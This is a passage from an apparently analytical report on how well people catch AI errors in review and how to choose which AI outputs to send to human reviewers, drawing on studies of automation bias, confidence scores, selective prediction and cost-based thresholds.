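The first block also gives a range for the rate of false overrides. The AI was right about nine of the ten recordings. Participants' accuracy was 81.5%, so they rejected 9.5% of the right answers if they never caught the wrong one, and 20.6% if they always caught it. Both figures are far above the 0.2% in the running example. Heart sounds are hard to classify, and most documents are probably easier to judge, but a company that expects its reviewers to accept correct work should check whether they do.

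Schlicker and colleagues also tested a popular remedy, in which people record their own judgement before they see the AI's, and found that it didn't help. In the last block, the half of participants who did this were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial judgements were no less accurate in the later blocks than in the earlier ones, but they still gave up too many right answers. Their confidence in those initial judgements also fell. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

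Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5% said it had got worse. Someone who reviews one case at a time can't easily notice a change in the error rate, so a company shouldn't rely on its reviewers to report one.

The experiment has limits. The AI deteriorated within 40 recordings and always in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, which makes that block hard to compare with the others. Participants knew each patient's age group and sex and the recording's location on the body, but they had no vital signs and could not see the patient.

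### What training and experience add

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

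Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages include the three cases in which the advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those three, the physicians who received flawed recommendations were right on about 62% of the cases with planted errors.

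As Sánchez points out, every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the result doesn't show that training is useless. Untrained physicians might have done worse. The trial also had no group that worked without the AI, so some of the gap may be due to good advice helping one group, not only to bad advice harming the other.

The effect may also have little to do with AI, since wrong information from any source might mislead physicians just as much. In an experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. If so, teaching reviewers to distrust AI addresses only part of the problem, and they also need a way to find out that a particular piece of advice is wrong. The explanation doesn't change the estimated catch rate, and the company loses $5,000 whatever the reason for the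 miss. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a prompt to make physicians more careful.

Reviewers also don't necessarily learn from seeing the results of their decisions. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave 105 physicians a series of 60 fictitious patients, whom an AI had labelled as either highly or barely sensitive to a drug. The labels were meaningless, since 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians saw each outcome immediately but generally kept trusting the labels. In a second experiment the drug had no effect, and the physicians did not notice that either.

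The physicians' choices may have made the labels look right. Suppose a doctor treats 80% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 60% of the others. About 60% of the first group will recover, compared with 50% of the second, even though the drug works equally well in both. The doctor would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other to discover the mistake. A document reviewer is often in a worse position, because the consequences of an approved error may take months to appear or never reach the reviewer.

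### At which step a check fails

A low catch rate could mean that reviewers don't bother to check, that they check the wrong things, or that they don't understand what they find. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people with at least basic programming skills each use a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits software by itself, for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic tests in two, and had a silent defect in two, meaning that it passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions.

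People readily found the faults that the tests exposed. The silent defects were much harder, and Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each of the 71 for which they had results:

| Step | Tasks that reached it | Share of the previous step |
|---|---:|---:|
| The code contained a silent defect | 71 | |
| The participant did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 | 92% |
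| The participant checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 62% |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 | 88% |
| The participant recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| The participant fixed it | 26 | 87% |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, so the final catch rate was 28 out of 71, or 39%.

By far the most common reason for missing an error was that the participant did some checking but didn't check anything relevant. In 23 tasks the participant only did things like rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. One task, for instance, was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

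The company would probably fix more defects by directing reviewers to task-specific risks than by getting more of them to check. If every participant had done at least some checking, and the later steps had gone as before, the main route would have fixed about 40% of the defects instead of 37%. If everyone who checked had examined a risk specific to the task, it would have fixed about 60%. An instruction to "review carefully" mostly addresses the failure to check at all, while a list of the requirements that the automatic tests don't cover would address the failure to check task-specific risks.

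Losses at the later steps are smaller but more surprising. In five tasks, the participant produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. In another four, they recognised the defect but failed to repair it. Counting an error as caught whenever a log shows that the reviewer opened the right source and ran the right comparison would therefore overstate the catch rate.

Skill made a large difference. Beginners fixed 16.7% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. How often people used AI agents made no detectable difference. Catch rates varied even more by defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so if a company tests its reviewers on only a few errors, the result may depend more on which errors it chose than on the reviewers' skill.

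Participants had little idea when they had missed something. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in place. They saw their results after three tasks, and in the second round the catch rate rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, but their confidence hardly changed. They were better at choosing what to check and at recognising what they found, though they did not check more often.

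The benefit of a visible failure may also fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved just six people, so the result is suggestive at best. If the effect is real, a reviewer who sees about 99 correct documents between errors would probably lose the benefit before the next error appeared.

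Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that difference is presumably time spent on the repair, so it doesn't show that longer reviews cause more catches. In the running example, extending the review from five to ten minutes would add $10 per document and would be worthwhile only if it raised the catch rate by more than 20 percentage points.

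The programmers in the study checked in 92% of tasks but fixed only 39% of the defects, so asking people whether they check is a poor substitute for testing them. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), for example, reports that about 75% of those who answered the question in a US survey said they checked AI output at least some of the time, which doesn't show how many errors they caught.

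### When experts can check against the record

The most encouraging evidence comes from *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), which used the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each patient, one alone and one with AMIE, an experimental medical AI system from Google. The second cardiologist could read AMIE's full assessment and question it in a chat. Subspecialists then judged both assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones, and missing important content in 17.8% and 37.4% respectively.

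The cardiologists reported a probably clinically significant hallucination by AMIE in 6.5% of cases (seven patients). O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that under a cardiologist's oversight, hallucinations "are most often identified", but the count comes from the cardiologists' own reports. It leaves out any hallucination that fooled them, so the share they caught is unknown. The blinded ratings are better evidence, and they show that the cardiologists with AMIE did better work overall, even if some of AMIE's errors remain among the 13.1%.

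It probably helped that the reviewers were trained cardiologists working in their own field, whereas many of the people in the heart-sound and programming experiments were students or had only moderate skill. It probably also helped that the cardiologists had time to ask questions. When one challenged AMIE about an abnormality of the heart muscle, its reply acknowledged that the report did not mention one.

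Above all, the cardiologists could check AMIE's claims against the patient's record. Someone with the imaging report open can easily notice an invented finding. The cardiologists also had information that AMIE lacked. In one case, AMIE concluded that one of two measurements of heart function must be wrong because they contradicted each other. The chart showed that the patient had been treated between the two tests, so both were right. By contrast, someone listening to an ambiguous heart sound can rely only on their own judgement, which the AI's answer has called into question.

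A trial of a different medical chatbot also gives some reassurance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's text wholesale. But this doesn't show how many of its errors they caught, because doctors can restate a chatbot's wrong conclusion in their own words.

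The company should estimate separate catch rates for errors that a reviewer can check and errors that they can't. Suppose 60 of the 100 monthly errors contradict a source that the reviewer has open, and the reviewer catches 80% of these. The other 40 depend on an exhibit that nobody attached, and the reviewer catches 5% of those. The overall catch rate is 50%, as in the running example. Reading more carefully could catch at most 12 more of the errors that contradict an open source. Attaching the exhibits could catch up to 30 more of the others, if reviewers then caught them at the same 80% rate.

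### From a test result to a planning figure

Most of these experiments contained many more errors than a company would see from a system that is right 99% of the time:

| Source | Share of cases with a target or error | Share that people caught |
|---|---|---|
| Evans and colleagues, laboratory session | 50% | 88% |
| Evans and colleagues, normal work | About 1% | 70% |
| Epping and colleagues | 10% | 48.9% |
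| Dratsch and colleagues, as Sánchez reports | 30% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 33% silent, 33% visible | 39% of the silent defects |
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 100% | 58% |

The rows differ in too many ways to show a trend. People caught a smaller share of silent defects at an error rate of 33% than of cancers at a rate of 1%, because the tasks and people differed. Only the two mammogram rows compare the same cases at different error rates.

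Artificial conditions can also lower the share of errors that participants catch. Researchers may choose errors that are unusually hard to spot, and participants know that a missed error won't harm any patient or customer. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues that the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't seem to deserve much effort. A company's own reviewers, working on its own documents with the sources open, might do better than any of the people in the lower four rows.

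A test on the company's own documents is therefore a better starting point than any published figure, but the result needs to be corrected for how rare errors are in actual use. When the share of cases with something to find fell from 50% to about 1%, the odds of a miss rose by a factor of about 3.1 in the mammogram study and about 5.7 in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. If the company's reviewers catch 80% of the errors in a test batch where half of the documents are wrong, these factors would lower their catch rate to 56% or 41%. This method is rough, since factors measured on images may not hold for contracts, but it is more realistic than using the 80% unchanged.

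At a 1% error rate, the correction reduces the net value of a review from about $29 a document to $17 or $9.50, but the company should still review everything. At a 0.3% error rate, the correction turns an estimated gain of about $1 a document into a loss of between $2.60 and $4.85. That error rate is even lower than the rates in the experiments behind the correction.

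## Choosing which outputs to send to a person

A company that would lose money by reviewing every document may still gain by reviewing some of them. Suppose a score ranks the month's 10,000 documents by how likely they are to be wrong, and the top 1,000 contain 80 of the 100 errors. As before, the reviewer catches half of the errors, costs $10 a document and spoils 2 of every 1,000 correct documents. Reviewing only the top 1,000 gains about $189,000 a month, or $18.90 per document produced. On the same per-document basis, reviewing everything gains about $14, and reviewing a random 1,000 gains about $1.40.

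Selective escalation is better than full review because the other 9,000 documents contain only 20 errors. That is an error rate of 0.22%, half the break-even rate of 0.44%, so reviewing them would cost about $99,000 in fees and false overrides to prevent $50,000 of losses. If the overall error rate fell to 0.1% and the score ranked documents just as well, reviewing the top 1,000 would still gain about $0.90 per document, averaged over all 10,000. Reviewing a random 1,000 would lose $0.85 per document, and full review would lose $8.50.

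These figures assume that the reviewer catches half of the errors in the queue too. The prevalence effect should help, since 8% of the queue is wrong instead of 1%, but the errors there may also be harder to recognise. Experiments on routing, such as Shi and colleagues' comparison of 260 configurations, could test this. The bigger assumption is that a score can put 80% of the errors into 10% of the documents, even though, by definition, no score picks out unpredictable errors.

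### Chow's rule

The oldest method for deciding which cases to refer to a person is Chow's rule, from 1970. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and referring the case carries a loss of $c$, the system should give its answer only when the probability that it is right exceeds $1-c$. With $c = 0.2$, it should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on whether the probability exceeds this threshold, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision.

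In the running example, let $q(x)$ be the probability that document $x$ is wrong. If reviewers were perfect, the company should escalate a document whenever its expected loss $q(x)L$ exceeded the $10 fee, that is, when $q(x)$ was above 0.2%. With the actual reviewer, the threshold is 0.44%, the break-even rate applied to one document at a time. Fees and losses can also differ between documents, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a referral cost that depends on the case. If an error in a contract would cost $401,000, the company should escalate the contract when $q(x)$ is above about one in 18,000, which in practice means always.

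Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the estimates are far from the true values. Rare errors make this worse, because the threshold falls between 99% and 100% confidence. A model that outputs its confidence in whole percentages can't output 99.6%, so the company would have to escalate everything marked 99 and nothing marked 100.

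### Error rate against coverage

*Selective classification*, which El-Yaniv and Wiener set out in 2010, doesn't need exact probabilities or a price for each error. The company decides what share of cases it is willing to refer, or what error rate it will accept, and the score only has to put the cases in a useful order. If $r(x)$ is a risk score and the system accepts every output with a score of at most $\tau$, then

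$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = P(r(x) \le \tau), \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = P(\text{wrong} \mid r(x) \le \tau)$$

Plotting risk against coverage shows the effect of each threshold $\tau$. In the running example, the risk is 1% at full coverage and 0.22% at 90% coverage. A perfect ranking would reduce the risk to zero at 99% coverage, while an uninformative ranking would leave it at 1% at every coverage level.

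The curve is a fairer way to compare two systems than a common threshold. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave 1,373 medical examination questions to Jev and GPT-6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol reported higher confidence, so a 90% confidence threshold accepted 93.2% of its answers, compared with 52.9% of Jev's. Jev looked much safer at that threshold because 93.4% of its accepted answers were right, compared with 85.9% of GPT-6 Sol's. But when a stricter threshold accepted 52.8% of GPT-6 Sol's answers, 94.2% of those were right, so Jev's better calibration didn't allow more of its answers to be accepted at the same accuracy.

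*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) found similar differences among 13 decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Among answers with a probability of at least 90%, the models' error rates ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%. Jev and another model, Solar Decide, both had an average probability of about 98% on these answers, but Jev was right 98.3% of the time and Solar Decide 89.2%. The company therefore has to test a threshold again on its own documents, even if it worked for another model or a vendor recommends it.

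### Allowing for the reviewer's weak spots

A document can be very likely to contain an error and still be a poor choice for review, if the reviewer wouldn't find the error. *Learning to defer* takes this into account by modelling the person as well as the AI. Madras and colleagues developed the approach in *Predict Responsibly* (2017). Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best rule for cases where every mistake costs the same. If $\eta_y(x)$ is the probability that $y$ is the right answer to case $x$, $Y$ is the right answer and $M$ is the person's answer, the system should hand over the case when

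$$\max_y \eta_y(x) \le P(M = Y \mid x)$$

The AI should hand a case to a person when the person is at least as likely to be right as the AI. An AI that is only 70% sure should keep the case if the person would be right 60% of the time.

Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the AI together with the rule that decides which cases go to a person. They illustrate the benefit with two groups of cases, where an expert classifies the larger group perfectly and the AI is too simple to fit both groups. If the AI is trained separately, it fits a compromise between the groups and does badly on both. With joint training, the AI fits the smaller group and the rule sends the larger one to the expert. A company that buys its AI usually can't retrain it, but the company can still learn which cases its reviewers handle well.

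In the running example, this means using a different catch rate for each kind of document. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors that contradict an open source, the break-even error probability for those documents is about 0.27%. If they catch only 5% of the errors that depend on a missing exhibit, it is 4.4%. The company should therefore review a document of the first kind with a 1% chance of error before one of the second kind with a 4% chance. Chow's rule with a single catch rate would rank the document with the 4% chance first.

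The data is hard to get. The company needs to know how its reviewers did on documents with known errors, but 10,000 documents contain only 100 errors, too few to estimate a catch rate for many kinds. The catch rates may also change once the rule is in use. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) object that earlier work on assigning cases between people and AI ignores how people's effort and expectations change with the cases they receive.

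Agarwal and colleagues instead propose measuring how accurate people are at each level of AI confidence, and automating the cases where the AI alone does better. In an online experiment, participants judged whether statements were true after seeing the AI's probability. When the AI was confident, people were less accurate than the AI alone because they gave too much weight to their own judgement. The best policy automated the confident cases and sent people the uncertain ones. Some of the AI's confident answers were still wrong, but participants reviewing them would have introduced more errors than they corrected. In a second experiment, Agarwal and colleagues tested five policies and found that they had predicted the accuracy of each to within 1.6 percentage points.

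### What conformal methods guarantee

All of these methods need a threshold, and a threshold chosen on a small set of graded documents may do worse on the next batch. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, set one classifier's threshold to give 97% accuracy. Accuracy was 94.2% on new answers from the same datasets, so the error rate was nearly twice the intended 3%.

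*Conformal* methods leave a margin for this kind of bad luck. In one version, the company grades $n$ documents and counts, for each possible threshold, the number $k$ that are wrong but would have been accepted. It then uses the threshold that accepts the most documents while keeping

$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The chance that a new document is both wrong and accepted is then at most $\alpha$. The guarantee holds for any AI, any score, and any finite number of graded documents. If the company wants at most 0.2% of its documents to be unreviewed errors and has graded 10,000, it can choose a threshold that would have let through 19 errors. If it has graded only 300, it can't accept any documents, because even with $k = 0$ the left side is 0.33%.

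This guarantee is an average over all documents and over all the sets of graded documents that the company might have drawn, so it doesn't apply to each group of documents separately. For example, if 5% of the documents were under an unfamiliar legal system, 2.1% of those could get through with errors and the overall rate would still be within the 0.2% limit, provided the rate for the rest was 0.1%.

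The guarantee also assumes that graded and new documents are *exchangeable*, meaning that any ordering of them would have been equally likely. A new model version, a new client or a change in the law can break this assumption. Alves and Vermeersch did not use a conformal method, but their results show how much a shift can lower accuracy. Their best score gave 95% accuracy at a fixed threshold on familiar kinds of question and 88% on six new datasets.

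A conformal method doesn't make the score better at finding errors. If the score can't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones and the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the company has to send about 8,000 of the 10,000 documents to reviewers to meet the 0.2% limit. The guarantee would be valid, but the company would save little work.

### Confidence signals for language models

The simplest signal is the model's own statement of how confident it is, which adds only a few words to the output. Other signals need access to the model's internal workings, a set of graded answers, or many more model runs. Alves and Vermeersch compared several on 10,705 answers from a small open model, Gemma 2 2B, which was right 81% of the time:

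| Signal | What it requires | AUROC | Answers accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Stated confidence | A few more words of output | 0.57 | 0% |
| The same model judging its answer | A second call to the model | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| A separate decision model | One run of another model | 0.74 | 0.2% |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | A provider that reveals token probabilities | 0.80 | 15.4% |
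| Classifiers that read the question and answer | Graded answers | 0.80 | 9.0% to 22.7% |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | Access to the model, and graded answers | 0.88 | 62.1% |

The last column shows why AUROC alone is a poor way to choose a signal. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a strict accuracy target depends only on whether the most confident answers are right. With the probe, 43% of the answers in the review queue were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers. But Alves and Vermeersch trained it on about 75,000 graded answers, and it did worse on new kinds of question. Its average AUROC on the six new datasets was 0.82, and it could accept only 20.7% of answers at 95% accuracy, even with a threshold chosen on those same answers.

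Stated confidence is more useful from larger models, but its quality varies widely. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions each and found AUROCs from 0.50 to 0.81. On average, confidence was most informative in applied and professional subjects (0.75) and least in formal reasoning and natural science (about 0.66). *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) found AUROCs from 0.68 to 0.86 for three small models that graded students' work. The weakest of them used only three confidence values, which leaves almost no choice of threshold.

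A company might respond to Cacioli's results by setting a separate threshold for each subject, but that makes sense only with many known errors in each one. Half of the model-and-subject combinations in the study had 20 errors or fewer, and the pattern across subjects for any one model was mostly noise. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5 had an AUROC of 0.92, but the newer GPT-5.5 made no errors in 135 trials, so its AUROC was undefined.

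Decision models have a similar range. The 13 that Freyer and colleagues tested had AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.90. *Jev in Medicine* found that Jev's AUROC fell from 0.85 on examination questions to 0.65 on complex diagnostic cases. On those cases, even answers with at least 90% probability were wrong about a quarter of the time.

Running the model repeatedly to see whether its answers agree costs much more. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data in which models answered each question 50 times, at about 50 times the cost of answering once, and found that agreement was only weakly related to accuracy. GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the graduate-level science questions. On those questions, where its answers looked safest, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time.

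*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy, which also needs repeated answers, with a probe on four small open models. On trivia questions, entropy had AUROCs from 0.75 to 0.88 and the probe from 0.75 to 0.89, and neither was consistently better. The two were only moderately correlated, and combining them generally worked better than using entropy alone. The gain came partly from cases where the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so entropy was zero but the probe often indicated a high risk.

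Ambiguous questions can also make uncertainty measures less reliable. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), ambiguity lowered the AUROC of all 16 measures tested on Llama 3.1 8B, with the best falling from 0.87 to 0.83. A vague instruction from a client might similarly weaken these measures in a drafting system.

### Disagreement between models

A second model can reveal errors that the first repeats with full confidence. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) measured how improbable one model's answer was according to another. This takes a single pass through the second model and requires no new text or graded answers. On a test of general knowledge, the measure had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own entropy. Comparing complete answers from both models can work better, but Gorbett and Jana estimate that it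 takes ten to a hundred times as much computation.

Disagreement can't expose an error that both models make. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied models that judged whether claims were true. If each model has an error rate $p$ and the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, their formula for the share of one model's errors that the other exposes simplifies to

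$$(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

With one type of probe, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but hardly changed how often both models accepted the same false claim (9.8% within families and 8.9% across them). With another type of probe, that rate was slightly higher across families than within them. At those error rates, much of the overlap would have occurred even if the models' errors had been independent.

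The same formula favours mixed families more when errors are rare. At a 1% error rate, two models with independent errors would almost never be wrong together, so nearly all of the overlap comes from the correlation. With a correlation of 0.36, the second model would expose 63 of the 100 monthly errors, and with 0.26 it would expose 73. If each document were a single yes-or-no decision, the models would disagree on only about 147 documents at the lower correlation, and half of those would be errors by the first model. That would be an excellent review queue, but it requires a second model that is also right 99% of the time. Nobody has shown that correlations measured on weaker models hold at that level. Two drafts of a contract will always differ somewhere, so the company would also have to compare specific decisions, such as whether a clause applies.

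### Fixed triggers

A company can also set rules that send certain outputs to a person, such as every contract above a certain value or every document under an unfamiliar legal system. These rules are easy to apply and don't depend on the model's confidence. They are most useful when the company knows the stakes in advance, as with the 100 major contracts. A rule is useful only if the cases it selects have higher stakes, a higher error rate or a higher reviewer catch rate than average.

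Fixed triggers also help when the score is weak. If the model's confidence doesn't predict errors in tax clauses well, for example, the company can review all documents with tax clauses and use the score for the rest. Reviewers will then read many documents that have no errors.

### How good the score has to be

The assumption that 10% of the documents contain 80% of the errors is demanding. If the scores of right and wrong documents follow two normal curves with the same spread, it requires an AUROC of about 0.94. Under the same assumption, weaker scores give the following results for a queue of 1,000 documents:

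| AUROC | Share of errors in the queue | Gain per document at a 1% error rate | Gain per document at a 0.1% error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.94 | 80% | $18.90 | $0.90 |
| 0.88 | 64% | $14.90 | $0.50 |
| 0.80 | 46% | $10.40 | $0.05 |
| 0.70 | 29% | $6.15 | −$0.35 |
| 0.50 | 10% | $1.40 | −$0.85 |

At a 1% error rate, the score needs an AUROC of about 0.87 before a queue of this size beats reviewing everything. Only the best signals in the recent tests reach that level, and mostly on familiar kinds of question. With a weaker score, the company should use a longer queue. At a 0.1% error rate, a score with an AUROC of 0.80 barely breaks even, but that is still far better than reviewing everything, which loses $8.50 a document.

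There is little evidence from systems that are nearly always right. The closest comes from Madrid-García and colleagues, who also tested GPT-6 Luna on the 172 rheumatology questions in Spanish and English, where it got four wrong in each language. A 90% threshold deferred 37 answers in Spanish, including three of the errors, and 45 in English, including all four. About one deferred answer in twelve was wrong, similar to the 8% in the running example, but the company's queue would have to be more than twice as long to defer the same share of outputs. Four errors in each language are also far too few to tell whether the score identifies errors well or did so here by chance.

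### Confident errors

On the 1,373 questions in *Jev in Medicine*, GPT-6 Sol made 237 errors, 180 of them with at least 90% confidence. Raising the confidence threshold for accepting an answer without review would send some of these errors to a person and still accept many correct answers, which had even higher confidence. But a threshold that accepted only about half of the answers still accepted roughly 42 errors. These are much harder to catch by raising the threshold, because the model's confidence in them was as high as in its best answers.

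In the running example, 20 confident errors remain among the 9,000 documents that nobody reviews. Suppose the company tries to catch them by raising the confidence score a document needs to skip review. If the score doesn't distinguish these errors from the correct documents around them, every 900 documents added to the queue contain two errors, and the reviewer catches one. Reviewing those 900 documents costs about $9,900 and prevents a $5,000 loss. To catch ten of the 20 errors, the reviewers would have to read all 9,000 documents, nine times as many as they read before.

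Phillips and colleagues found the same limit when they tried to meet strict error targets. For one model on biomedical questions, entropy-based scores couldn't bring the error rate below 15% without rejecting nearly everything. Thresholds tuned for stricter targets left the actual error rate well above those targets. Adding the probe helped because it supplied information that entropy lacked.

If a score can't distinguish wrong outputs from correct ones, escalating by score amounts to random sampling. The 1,000 documents in the queue then contain about 10 errors, and the reviewer catches five. The company might not notice the problem, since the queue is the expected length and the reviewer does find errors. It would have to check documents outside the queue to learn that the queue was missing 90 errors.

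Confidence can be high even when no right answer exists. *Jev in Medicine* included 100 questions about a fictional organ, and Jev chose "I don't know" for only ten of them. It may help to warn the model that a question could be unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho cite an earlier test in which GPT-4o recognised 3.7% of unanswerable questions with a standard prompt and 44% to 52% with prompts that mentioned that possibility. A drafting system could similarly be asked, as a separate question, whether it has every exhibit the document refers to.

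### Setting a threshold with fixed reviewer hours

Most teams have a fixed number of review hours, which determines the threshold. Suppose the company's reviewers have 100 hours a month. The 100 major contracts come first and take 50 hours at 30 minutes each. The other 50 hours are enough for 600 documents at five minutes each. The company should sort last month's remaining 9,900 documents by risk score, from highest to lowest, and set the threshold at the score of the 600th, so that it escalates about the riskiest 6%.

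The company should then look at the documents just below the threshold. If about 2% of them are wrong, reviewing one more would gain about $39 after paying the reviewer, and the company should buy more hours. If fewer than 0.44% are wrong, the threshold is already too strict, and the reviewers should stop before their hours run out. To find the error rate near the threshold, the company has to check some of these documents thoroughly.

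Reading times can change the order. *Flow-by-Flow* contrasts a patent application with three claims and ten pages with one that has fifty claims and 120 pages. When hours are short, the company should rank documents by the expected benefit per minute,

$$\frac{q(x)\,d\,L - (1-q(x))\,f\,M}{t(x)}$$

where $t(x)$ is the reading time. A five-minute document with a 3% chance of error gives about $15 of benefit a minute. A 40-minute document with a 10% chance gives about $6, so the shorter one should come first even though it is less likely to be wrong.

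A threshold based on last month's scores needs regular adjustment. An upgrade that makes the model state higher confidence could nearly empty the queue overnight without making any document safer. Scores can also vary between runs. In Freyer and colleagues' tests, Jev's probability for its chosen answer stayed exactly the same across three runs for only 45% of the questions, so a document near the threshold might pass if scored again. The company should score each document once and keep the result. If hundreds of documents tie at the threshold, it can choose which to review by stakes, or at random.

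In a busy month, the company should adjust the threshold so that reviewers skip the documents ranked least risky and have time to read the riskiest ones carefully.

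## Showing uncertainty so that a reviewer can act on it

After a score sends a document to a reviewer, the reviewer still has to find any error in it. In the company's queue of 1,000 documents, 920 are right, and knowing that a document is riskier than average doesn't tell the reviewer which clause to check. When the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed a defect, it was usually because they had checked the wrong things. A display that shows reviewers where to look could therefore raise the catch rate a good deal, while one that only makes them more cautious may just add false overrides.

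Take the agreement in which "Trademarks" means only the names in Exhibit A. Suppose the AI has drafted advice that the distributor must report a similar name that isn't on the list. The screen could show uncertainty about this advice in several ways:

| Form | What the reviewer would see | What the reviewer can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | "92% confident" | Compare documents and decide how long to spend on each |
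| Phrase | "I'm not sure, but the distributor must report it" | Judge roughly whether to check |
| Colour | An amber light beside the advice | Sort documents at a glance |
| Highlighted words | Shading on "Trademarks" | Start checking at a particular place |
| Range of answers | "Must report" and "need not report", each with its reading of the clause | See whether the doubt affects the decision |
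| Evidence without a verdict | The definition in Exhibit A | Settle the question |

The reviewer could see that the advice is wrong only from the evidence. Presenting the evidence is also the only way to show uncertainty that doesn't need a good confidence score, because the system can put the definition beside every clause that uses the word, however confident the AI is.

### What people take a confidence score to mean

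People disagree about what a confidence percentage measures, even though it looks precise. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as a measure of how closely the answer followed its source. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A reviewer who assumed the same would skip the check they are paid to do.

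The researchers then showed 5,151 people one chatbot answer each. Some of the answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at an average of 3.77 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference was tiny even though the percentage version of the display showed 85% for high confidence and 30% for low. Participants saw only a screenshot and had no reason to study it closely, but the result suggests that a confidence label alone has little effect on how accurate people think an answer is.

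The company's errors are also so rare that an accurate score would nearly always be above 90%. Many people would read 92% as a good mark, even though a document with that score is eight times as likely to be wrong as the average one. "Of 100 documents with this score, 8 were wrong" gives the same information and is harder to misread.

### Putting doubt into words

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong. Participants who saw the answers stated plainly got 63.9% of the questions right. When half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", participants got 72.8% right. People with no AI did at least as well, at 74.2%. The phrases helped mainly when the AI was wrong, raising accuracy on those questions from 33.0% to 47.8%. People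 without the AI got 64.7% of the same questions right. An impersonal version, "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

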